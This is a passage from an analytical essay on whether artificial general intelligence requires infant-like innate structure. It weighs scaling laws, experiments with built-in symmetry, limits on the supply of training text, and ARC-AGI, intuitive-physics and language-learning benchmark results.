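Frank offers two kinds of explanation. Memory and processing speed improve as the brain matures, and children also learn to learn, using the words and grammar they already have to work out what new words mean. Maturation may well be innate, but the knowledge that helps children learn new words is mostly acquired. Researchers can't separate the two effects using Frank's data, and parents' reports partly reflect how well children can pronounce things. Still, a sceptic can't attribute the whole gap between children and language models to what infants are born with.

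A word count also leaves out everything a child sees and touches. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes language models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on tests of grammar, but on tests of meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on artificial text did. So the models did best on grammar, the subject of the most famous nativist argument, and less well on knowledge that children can also get by looking at and handling things.

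### How quickly data outweighs a prior

A simple calculation shows how extra data could make up for missing innate structure. Suppose a learner wants to know how often an object that has gone behind a screen is still there when someone lifts the screen. Her prior is what she believes before she has watched any screens. If the prior carries as much weight as *k* observations, and she then makes *n* real ones, the rules of probability (in the simplest model of this kind) give

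estimate = (*k* × prior guess + *n* × observed frequency) / (*k* + *n*)

A prior worth *k* observations supplies *k*/(*k* + *n*) of the weight in an estimate after *n* data points. If *k* is 1,000, the prior supplies 91% of the weight after 100 data points, half after 1,000, 9% after 10,000 and 1% after 100,000.

A learner with 100 data points relies almost entirely on her prior, so it matters a great deal whether evolution gave her a good one, but with 100,000 data points it hardly matters. A learner who lacks an accurate prior can catch up with one who has it by making another 1,000 observations, which might take an infant months but would add very little to a modern training set.

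But this learner has only one number to estimate, whereas someone learning a language or how the physical world works has to estimate an enormous number of things, many of which rarely come up. However much data she has seen, there are always rarer cases she knows little about, and the right structure could help with each of them. Structure might then save her a fixed *proportion* of her data instead of a fixed amount, and the extra data she would need without it would keep growing.

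### When extra data is cheap and when it is ruinous

Researchers describe how performance improves with data by fitting a scaling law, often of this form:

L = L₀ + A/n^α

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the system predicts data it has not seen, and *n* is the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain however much data the system had. The rest of the loss starts at a level set by A and shrinks as *n* grows, at a rate set by the exponent α.

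Suppose that some piece of structure halves A. A system without it can reach the same loss by using *m* times as much data, where

A/(mn)^α = (A/2)/n^α, so m = 2^(1/α)

The multiplier *m* is 4 when α is 0.5 and 1,024 when α is 0.1. Making up for missing structure takes relatively little extra data in the first case but could take an impractical amount in the second. A developer who already uses 10 trillion tokens would need 40 trillion in the first case and about 10 quadrillion in the second.

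Structure might instead change α. If it raised α from 0.1 to 0.2 and left A unchanged, a system without the structure would need *n*² examples to match a system that had it and used *n*, so a million examples would become a trillion. The advantage of such a structure grows with scale, whereas a structure that halves A reduces the data needed by the same factor at every scale. The worst case for the empiricist is a structure that lowers L₀, because no amount of data would make up for its absence.

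The no-substitute premise (that feasible training can neither produce the missing structure nor make up for its absence) is therefore easier to defend if core knowledge changes α or L₀, or if it changes A where α is small. Nobody has measured these effects for core knowledge, but researchers have compared networks with and without simpler kinds of built-in structure, and the results vary.

### Experiments that build structure in or leave it out

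Research on image recognition has tested translational invariance, one of the items on Marcus's list of candidates for innate structure. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, so what it learns about a cat's ear in one corner carries over to the others. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and has to learn most of the relationships between them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared the two in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). With 1.3 million training images, transformers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million, the best transformer scored 88.55% on a standard test, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter as much computation to train. The researchers concluded that large-scale training beats inductive bias, the assumptions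 built into a network before it learns.

Later work qualified both parts of that result. Within months, Touvron and colleagues at Facebook had trained a transformer to 83.1% accuracy on the smaller set alone, partly by showing it altered copies of the images, so it did not need hundreds of millions of images to become competitive. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and found that they did as well as transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Built-in translational invariance seems to have been a head start that transformers could easily make up with data, but it did not hold convolutional networks back at larger scales.

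DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with a module designed around the fact that rotating or shifting a molecule does not change its shape. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped this built-in symmetry. Its developers used a more general network that worked directly on the coordinates of atoms, and trained it on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each molecule. The new system handled many more kinds of molecule and predicted how proteins bind to them more accurately than earlier specialised tools. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaFold 3 as an influential project whose developers found that built-in symmetry brought no benefit.

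AlphaFold 3 was not a controlled experiment, though, because its developers changed many other things at the same time. They also added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to its training data, so the older system's built-in structure may have shaped what the new one learned. And AlphaFold 3 learned a strict rule of chemistry only approximately, since 4.4% of its predictions in one set of tests had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one.

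In a controlled comparison, Brehmer and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to predict where three to ten rigid objects, falling and colliding in a simulation, would be a moment later. One kind was equivariant, meaning that if someone rotates the whole scene, its prediction automatically rotates in the same way. The other had to learn this. Over a thousandfold range of computing budgets, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the other's. Its advantage did not clearly grow or shrink with more computation, so in that respect the symmetry behaved like a change in A. The ordinary transformer's loss scaled as computation to the power −0.268, so it would have needed roughly 13 times the computation to match the equivariant one.

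Building in the symmetry also reduced the amount of data needed, but that saving was easy to match without it. When Brehmer and colleagues trained the ordinary transformer for thousands of passes on rotated, shifted and reflected copies of its training scenes, it needed no more original data than the equivariant one.

The comparison understates what built-in structure can do, because both networks started with some knowledge of objects. Half of each network's attention could link only parts of the same object, and the design forced each object to move as one rigid piece. In early trials, enforcing rigidity had improved performance substantially. A nativist could fairly point out that the researchers chose to build in solidity and cohesion, which are much closer to Spelke's core knowledge than rotational symmetry is.

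A study in chemistry was more favourable to nativists. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict their energies and the forces on their atoms. The networks ranged from one with no built-in rotational symmetry to one that represented it in great detail. Built-in structure improved the scaling exponents, which measure how quickly error falls as data and computing power increase.

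| Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for computation |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| Symmetry through simple vectors | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| Symmetry through distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| Symmetry through more complex geometric features | 0.75 | 0.403 |

Ten times as much data cuts the loss of the most structured network by a factor of 5.6 and that of the unstructured network by a factor of 2. The unstructured network would need about 260 times as much data to get the same improvement. It would need about 690 times as much computation to match what the most structured network gains from a tenfold increase. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried penalising the unstructured network for violating the symmetry, but this did not make its loss fall faster as computation increased. Training it on rotated copies of the molecules stopped it from overfitting when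 data was scarce, but the most structured network's lead still grew with more computation. They conclude that developers should not leave a network to discover basic symmetries by itself, especially at large scales.

The two studies got different results on rotated copies and on whether the benefit of symmetry grows with scale, and it isn't clear why. They used different tasks and designs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's four networks also differ in more than symmetry. For example, some combine information from more atoms at a time, so symmetry may not be the only cause of the higher exponents. Both studies were small by industrial standards. Brehmer and colleagues' largest runs used about a millionth of the computation that went into the largest language models of the time.

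These results refute the idea that built-in structure always stops mattering once there is enough data. They give less support to the claim that AGI needs *humanlike* structure. Rotational symmetry is a simple, exact law known to hold for molecules, but nobody has a comparable formula for what an agent is. If a programmer built a slightly wrong theory of agents into a network, the error might limit how well the network could ever perform. At a large enough scale, it would then do worse than a network without that structure.

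### What the Bitter Lesson leaves open

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argues for general methods over hand-coded knowledge, citing the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, hand-coded knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Sutton recommends building in only the methods a machine needs to discover structure for itself.

Transformer gives an example of what can go wrong when people write knowledge into a program by hand. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned their answers into a program of hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any expertise that the doctors could not put into words, and core knowledge that people cannot put into words would be left out in the same way.

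Sutton's bitter lesson is a good guide for engineers, but it is limited evidence about AGI. Chess and Go programs can generate as many games as they like by playing against themselves, but a program learning to run a hospital has no such supply of experience. Sutton also acknowledges that the successful vision networks of his day used convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so even the methods that succeeded had some built-in structure. His claim is also about the long run, and he doesn't say how long that is.

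"The Bitter Lesson" is mostly relevant to whether researchers or learning methods should find the structure. If general learning methods can find whatever structure intelligence requires, the no-substitute premise is false, but AGI might still need that structure. Someone could therefore accept both the essay's lesson and the requirement premise.

Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, argues in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017) that evolution found a set of biases specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to keep it versatile. Against arguments like Robert Long's, that evolution produced minds without starting from any knowledge, George says that evolution worked with proteins and cells, which already obeyed the physics of the world that the resulting animals had to survive in. Evolution therefore had assumptions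 about the world from the start, and engineers who try to evolve intelligence without any might find the search much harder, or impossible.

This is a fair point about a blind search through computer programs. It applies less to current training, which starts from text and video that people produced in the physical world and that already reflect physics and human interests. George planned to build in strong biases and relax some of them if better learning algorithms were developed. One can choose that approach expecting it to be more efficient, without believing that AGI is impossible any other way.

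### Rival hypotheses and unfamiliar situations

A sceptic can object that scaling laws count examples without asking what the examples can teach. Suppose two rules fit all the data equally well. By the rules of probability,

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under rule 1 / probability of the data under rule 2)

If both rules make the data equally probable, the data don't change the odds between them, so any preference the learner has for one rule must come from its inductive bias.

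More data can supply the informative examples a learner needs if they are rare, but not if they are absent. In the best-known case in the nativist literature, the rule for English questions, they are rare. Yang and colleagues found that 0.22% of sentences reveal the rule. At that rate, a million sentences contain about 2,200 informative ones, and a billion contain 2.2 million.

*Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (Hansen 2017) describes how an agent can learn the wrong bias from the wrong data. Hansen imagines an agent that learns to follow driving directions from various simulated teachers, a few of whom assume a strange geometry and say things like "drive until these parallel streets intersect". The agent could do well in training by learning to work out each teacher's geometry before setting off, but doing this on real roads would waste time. Hansen concludes that AI systems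 need inductive biases close to ours to be useful to us, but he proposes to produce them by training the systems in naturalistic situations. His argument therefore supports a weak form of the requirement premise and counts against the no-substitute premise, since he treats training as a source of humanlike bias.

Rival hypotheses become a problem only when a system leaves its training distribution, the range of situations from which its data came, and meets a case where their predictions differ. George gives an example from Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known network had learned to play at what its developers called human level. When George's team made changes as slight as altering the brightness of the screen, the network's performance collapsed, while people were unaffected. The network had presumably learned a hypothesis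 that fitted every screen it had seen but depended on their brightness.

Scaling laws offer little reassurance here, because researchers usually measure loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. A network that would fail whenever the lighting changed could still have a very low loss if the lighting never changed in examples from that source.

An empiricist can reply that developers should vary the brightness during training. The rotated molecules and scenes work the same way, by adding examples on which the wrong hypothesis fails. But somebody has to know what to vary. Engineers who vary brightness and orientation because they know these are irrelevant to most tasks are adding human understanding to the data. The alternative is to collect data so broad that nearly everything varies somewhere in it, which is roughly what the makers of language models do. The Breakout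 network was trained on only one game, so its failure shows how learning can go wrong but is little evidence of how often systems with much broader training will fail.

I think the sceptic's best objection to relying on scale is that AGI, at least on the demanding definition, has to cope with unfamiliar jobs, so we can't assume that broad training will cover everything it meets. But this doesn't establish that nothing can substitute for innate structure. Innate structure doesn't guarantee success in unfamiliar conditions either. Wood and colleagues' chicks kept their expectation about hidden objects in an artificial world where it was false. If the chicks had needed to find food there, a learner without that expectation would have done better.

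### How far the supply of text will stretch

Data can replace structure only if there is enough of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet and notes that developers are already approaching that limit. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens exceed it, which suggests that the estimate is rough or that companies also use other kinds of text. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI expected the supply to run out between 2026 and 2032.

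*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used to train language models on it grows fourfold. If both trends lasted five years, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computation but only 16% more text. The practical question is therefore how much more models can learn from a fixed body of text when developers use more computation.

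The obvious method is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but that the gains from further passes shrank quickly. Too much repetition does harm, because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

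Kim and colleagues found ways to push that point back. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computation. The usual recipe gave worse results when the model was too large or made too many passes over the data. They then strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large connection strengths and so makes memorising harder. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, results kept improving as models got larger. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one very large model. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two methods combined, even with unlimited computation. In a separate test, they took models that already had general training and trained them further on mathematical text. Using repetition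 and averaging, they got more improvement from 4 billion tokens than the standard method got from 73 billion.

Further gains look smaller. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second task to a training recipe with strong weight decay. The model had to predict each next word after some of the earlier words had been randomly blanked out. This helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. Standard scaling laws treat model size and data as separate terms, so they predict the same penalty at every size. Calculations with those laws will therefore overestimate how well very large models perform when they have to reuse their text.

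If four passes over the text and a fivefold gain in efficiency could be combined at the largest scales, existing text would go about 20 times as far. That would be more than enough if the missing structure were worth four times as much data, as in the example where α was 0.5, but developers would still be short by a factor of 50 if it were worth a thousand times as much. The assumption that the gains can be combined is generous, and it is also a long extrapolation, since DeepSeek's training set is about 160,000 times the size of the one Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. Even with a twentyfold gain, language models would still need at least a thousand times as much text as a child does.

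If text fell that far short, developers would need other kinds of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that video could add between 1 and 10 quadrillion tokens, and sensors in everyday devices another 100 quadrillion a year. That would cover even the thousandfold case. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and the report notes that developers need new techniques to extract the useful information. In fields such as mathematics and programming, models can also generate their own examples and check them automatically.

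Because text is finite, the premise that more data and computing power cannot replace innate structure is more plausible for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A system can get more mathematical training data by working through new problems, and it may need only a modest amount of extra text to master a rare grammatical construction. The premise is most plausible for knowledge that people seldom write down and that no program can check, such as what a stranger's hesitation means, though a system might learn some of that from video.

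## Whether current AI systems lack the knowledge that infants seem to have

Of the sceptic's six premises, the absence premise is the easiest to test. Researchers can test a machine on a task that depends on knowing, say, that hidden objects still exist, but the result is harder to interpret. If the system does well because training gave it the structure, the absence premise is false for that piece of knowledge. If it found some other way to do the task, the premise may still be true, but the task didn't require the missing structure. If engineers supplied the structure, by hand or through specially made training examples, the system has it, though perhaps only in the narrow form they thought of. A bad score can also mislead, because the test conditions may stop a machine from using knowledge it has.

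### Puzzles that presuppose only core knowledge

François Chollet published his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because a developer with enough data can get a machine to do almost any single task well. A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to control for what each already knows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes his condition that the tasks should assume four core knowledge systems (objects, agents, number and geometry) and "should not involve any acquired knowledge outside of these priors".

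Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and a new grid. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to the new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the test-taker gets two attempts.

Here is an invented puzzle in the same style. In the first pair, a green ring surrounds one black cell, which turns yellow. In the second, a green rectangle surrounds four black cells, which also turn yellow, but the black cells inside a green U beside it stay black. The new grid contains the green outline of a five-by-five square with a gap in the middle of the top side. What should happen to the nine black cells inside?

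Most people would probably leave them black, because the gap connects the inside of the square to the outside. But the examples fit equally well with a rule that turns a black cell yellow if there is green somewhere above it, below it, to its left and to its right. That rule would turn six of the nine cells yellow. The examples aren't enough to determine which rule is right, so a test-taker needs an inductive bias, and Chollet's design relies on people sharing one that favours ideas like "inside" and "outside".

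The puzzles don't test whether this bias is innate. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the assumed knowledge as something children typically acquire before age four, which leaves plenty of time to learn it. The public training puzzles also include, by design, every concept a test-taker will need. The puzzles don't cover everything on Elizabeth Spelke's list of core knowledge either. None of them requires knowing that social beings engage with one another, so a machine could solve them all and still lack that knowledge.

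### Scores on the first two versions

In 2020 the winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as developers made them much larger. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, briefly retraining a network on the examples in each puzzle. OpenAI then built models that reason at length before they answer, and in December 2024 one of them, o3, scored 87.5% at a very expensive setting.

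The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gives this history in its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper reports that language models still do poorly on the first version of the tests when they answer without such reasoning. So earlier systems may have lacked a way of working through an unfamiliar problem, rather than concepts of objects or shapes. If they had lacked the concepts, it isn't obvious why letting them reason for longer would have helped so much.

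The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 and requires more reasoning steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. Towards the end of the year, ARC Prize verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, at $30 per puzzle.

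Some of this progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the foundation did not tell Gemini 3 Deep Think which number stood for which colour when testing it. The model's written reasoning still used the correct colours, so its training data probably included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also ask a model to invent new puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would be really new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, whether or not anyone intended it. In that case, engineers supplied some of the structure through the training data.

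### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games are built on the ideas that objects persist and can block one another from view, that some things move with momentum or bounce, and that some pursue goals. They use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. To make it harder to prepare a system specifically for the test, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones.

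The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the AI takes, then

score for the level = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. This makes percentages hard to interpret, because an AI could get about 63% by completing every level with 26% more moves than the baseline, or by playing very efficiently but failing some of the later levels.

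The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the two-in-ten rule makes an average well below 100% likely.

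When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A sceptic could have taken this as strong evidence for the absence premise, since the games required little more than core knowledge. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

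### Why Astra got two different scores

Astra's two scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. A harness passes each new screen to the model, sends the model's move back to the game, and determines what the model can remember from earlier turns.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. OpenAI compared this to having to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games with this harness, it scored 13.3%. OpenAI then let the model keep its private reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of dropping old messages. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

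ARC Prize later added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which allows both features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on one of the private sets of games. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
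| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. It adds that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

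Although TNW is right about the comparison, the harness didn't supply any core knowledge. The Provider Adapter contains no concept of an object or a goal, and the same memory features would help a model write software, so they are innate structure only in the weak, domain-general sense. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore shows how much Astra depends on memory, and the lower score shows how well it can do by writing its own notes. Neither score suggests that Astra lacks the core knowledge that the games rely on.

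Other harnesses do supply knowledge of the games. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. We would expect this result if people had worked out a strategy for certain games and written it into the software.

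Gary Marcus's list of structures that might be innate included structured representations and operations over variables. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for its notes on each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Others assign names to controls or list a sequence of operations. Astra can therefore produce and use something like the algebraic representations Marcus had in mind, and nobody had to write this notation for it. The notes don't show whether its internal computations have the same form.

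The games were also meant to show how slowly machines learn from experience. Before the release, ARC Prize expected that an AI might need many more moves than a person even when it completed a game. Astra, run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It was therefore more sample-efficient than people *within* a game, although its training used far more data than any person gets.

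Training may still explain some of the result. Developers had months to generate similar games, and a tester who can only send a model screens and receive its moves can't check whether they did. Astra also received each screen as text, so it could have identified objects by comparing neighbouring symbols, without the kind of perception infants use. But the private games were new and often required combining several rules, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. Most plausibly, training had given Astra usable concepts of objects, space and goals, at least for small, orderly worlds.

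### Videos of impossible events

Tests of intuitive physics come closer to the experiments on infants. A researcher shows a model two nearly identical videos, one of which includes something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. If the model's predictions are further off for the impossible video, the researcher counts this as surprise, much as psychologists do when an infant looks longer. A model that can't tell the two videos apart will score about 50% by chance.

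Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a version of Yann LeCun's JEPA that learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On two other sets it was right 66% and 62% of the time. Models that predicted pixels instead of abstract summaries did little better than chance, as did multimodal language models of the time. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on a week of video beat chance.

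Nobody had built object permanence into V-JEPA, so its results are good evidence that a fairly general learner can acquire some of it from video. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge need not be hardwired. But their comparison also partly supports nativism, because the pixel-predicting models were trained on video too and learned much less. The learner's initial design made a great difference, although the useful part of that design was a domain-general way of making predictions.

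V-JEPA's knowledge was also patchy. It did well when an object disappeared or changed shape, and poorly when objects collided or when it had to remember something from earlier in the video. For instance, to judge whether an object should fall through a container, it had to remember an earlier shot showing whether the container had a bottom. A short memory could explain the failures on tests like this, as it explained part of Astra's lower score, but it would not explain the trouble with collisions.

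Some of the same researchers made the test harder in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its videos show more realistic and varied scenes and test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. People were almost always right, while most of the models scored at or near 50%.

This result supports the absence premise more than anything from ARC-AGI-3 does. If V-JEPA had acquired a general understanding of solid objects, its accuracy should not have fallen to chance in more complicated scenes. It may have learned regularities that hold in simple scenes but become unreliable when the camera moves or the background is cluttered. But the models date from mid-2025. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than half the time since then, so a sceptic who cites *IntPhys 2* should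 check how the latest models do on it.

The two kinds of test may also measure different things. Spelke's core systems work automatically, whereas Astra writes out where the objects are and reasons about them. A system could excel at this explicit reasoning and still fail to follow a ball through a crowded room. The premise that AI systems lack infants' knowledge would then be true of perception but false of reasoning. The sceptic would have to say which of these abilities AGI needs, and a robot in a kitchen presumably needs both.

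### Grammar from a child's supply of words

Training language models on about as many words as a child hears can show whether a general learner picks up grammar without having it built in. Yang and colleagues found that such models do better than chance on constructions that nativists have often cited, though the models may have learned a shortcut rather than the grammar.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on WikiText103, which contains roughly 100 million words from Wikipedia. Of the 48 models, 46 learned simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses, the same order as in 54 Hebrew-speaking children.

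However, when Evanson and colleagues looked more closely at the third stage, they found that the models had not learned the rule. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", the verb has to agree with "cat", but a model that matches it to the nearest noun, "lady", will also get it right. This shortcut fails on "The cats of the lady are hungry". In the hardest constructions, the models did no better than chance on sentences where the shortcut fails, and Evanson and colleagues concluded that they were using a heuristic in place of syntax. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of such sentences right, so the same general kind of learner seems to have acquired something closer to the rule once it had more data.

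The BabyLM Challenge tests how much engineers can improve language models without using more text. In its second round, entrants trained models on up to 100 million words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry combined two standard tasks, predicting the next word and filling in blanked-out words. Neither task contains any grammar, so the improvement doesn't mean that engineers supplied the linguistic structure. But models that used more computation did better on average, which suggests that part of the progress came from processing the same text more intensively, and it is unclear what the equivalent in a child would be. Entrants could also train on images paired with text, but none of them beat the organisers' own models on that track, so adding pictures, at least in the ways people had tried, did not supply whatever children get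 from seeing the world.

### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky has a different objection to language models. In a 2023 newspaper essay, he and two colleagues wrote that these models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. An impossible language might put a marker exactly four words after each verb. Human grammars don't seem to count words like this, and nativists take that as a sign that children are born with a bias towards certain kinds of rule. If a model has no such bias, then on this view its success with English is weak evidence about how people learn.

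In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They created the impossible languages by altering English text. In some versions they shuffled the words or reversed part of each sentence, and in others they placed grammatical markers a fixed number of words after the verb. They trained GPT-2 models on each version and on ordinary English. The models learned ordinary English more readily, so they have a bias of some kind, although nobody designed it to match human grammar.

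The linguist Tim Hunter (2025) replied that this comparison misses the central question. Nativists are mainly interested in whether a learner prefers rules about phrases to rules about word counts. The counting experiment compared a rule that puts the marker four words after the verb with one that puts it right next to the verb, and a learner can follow the second rule without recognising phrases. The models may learn relations between nearby words more easily.

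Later evidence is mixed. *Anything Goes?* (Xiulin Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments to 12 languages. GPT-2 mostly learned a real language more easily than its impossible versions, but it learned some impossible versions of one language more easily than some other real languages. It also showed no preference for word orders that occur in human languages over orders that don't, as long as phrases stayed together. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have some humanlike biases, but weaker ones than people have.

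So the absence premise has some support here, at least for small models of an old design. This helps the sceptic's case less than one might expect, because language models write fluent English anyway. A machine that could also learn languages humans can't would have a broader ability than ours, and it is hard to see how that would delay AGI. Lacking the bias would matter if it made learning so inefficient that developers ran out of text, but that question concerns the no-substitute premise.

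### Whether passing tests is evidence of general intelligence

A more general objection is that none of these scores could show that a machine has what people have. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response to a 2026 *Nature* essay that claimed AGI had already arrived. They argue that "AGI" has historically meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that defenders of the claim have weakened the term to mean high benchmark scores. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and companies have strong financial reasons to train models on the tests themselves or on similar material.

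They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Similarly, language models and human evaluators often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources, but the people became less confident when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident.

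Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that success on a benchmark isn't sufficient for AGI. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In its report on the model that reached 100%, TecStudio also mentions users' complaints about the model's failures.

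The essay's argument about processes has less force against a forecast, because a machine that matched people by a method unlike ours would still be an AGI. The method matters because it may predict where the machine will fail. The essay's evidence of actual failures is therefore more relevant. For example, it cites medical models that answer correctly even when key information is missing, but become unstable when the input changes slightly. Some of its other evidence is weak. Two of the workplace studies it cites date from 2023, before the first reasoning models, and slow reorganisation may partly explain why few firms report large returns from AI.

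The objection also doesn't establish that current systems lack this knowledge. If a high score can't show that a system has some structure, a low score, such as the 0.50% at the release of ARC-AGI-3, can't easily show that the system lacks it. A sceptic needs failures that persist even when a model has adequate memory, a suitable way of receiving the input, and practice with the format, on a test that people should pass without special preparation. If the best models of late 2026 still scored at chance on *IntPhys 2* under those conditions, that would be serious evidence that they lack an infant's understanding of objects.

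A high score would count against the premise if the system still did well when a game was presented differently but kept the same underlying structure. Researchers could present a private ARC-AGI-3 game as a video, as a written description and as a set of blocks for a robot to move. A system with a general concept of a solid object should recognise the same game each time, while one that had learned patterns in grids of symbols would probably have to start again. Researchers could also look inside the network for a representation of where a hidden object is and alter it. If the system then expected the object to reappear in the altered place, in many kinds of scene, it would be hard to argue that it had only found a shortcut.

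## Building the missing structure by hand

If AGI needs some structure that present systems lack and training will not supply, somebody has to identify it and build it in. How hard that is depends partly on how much structure there is, and the size of the human genome limits that amount.

### How much a genome can hold

DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That has to specify the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil discounts repeated sequences and arrives at 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word.

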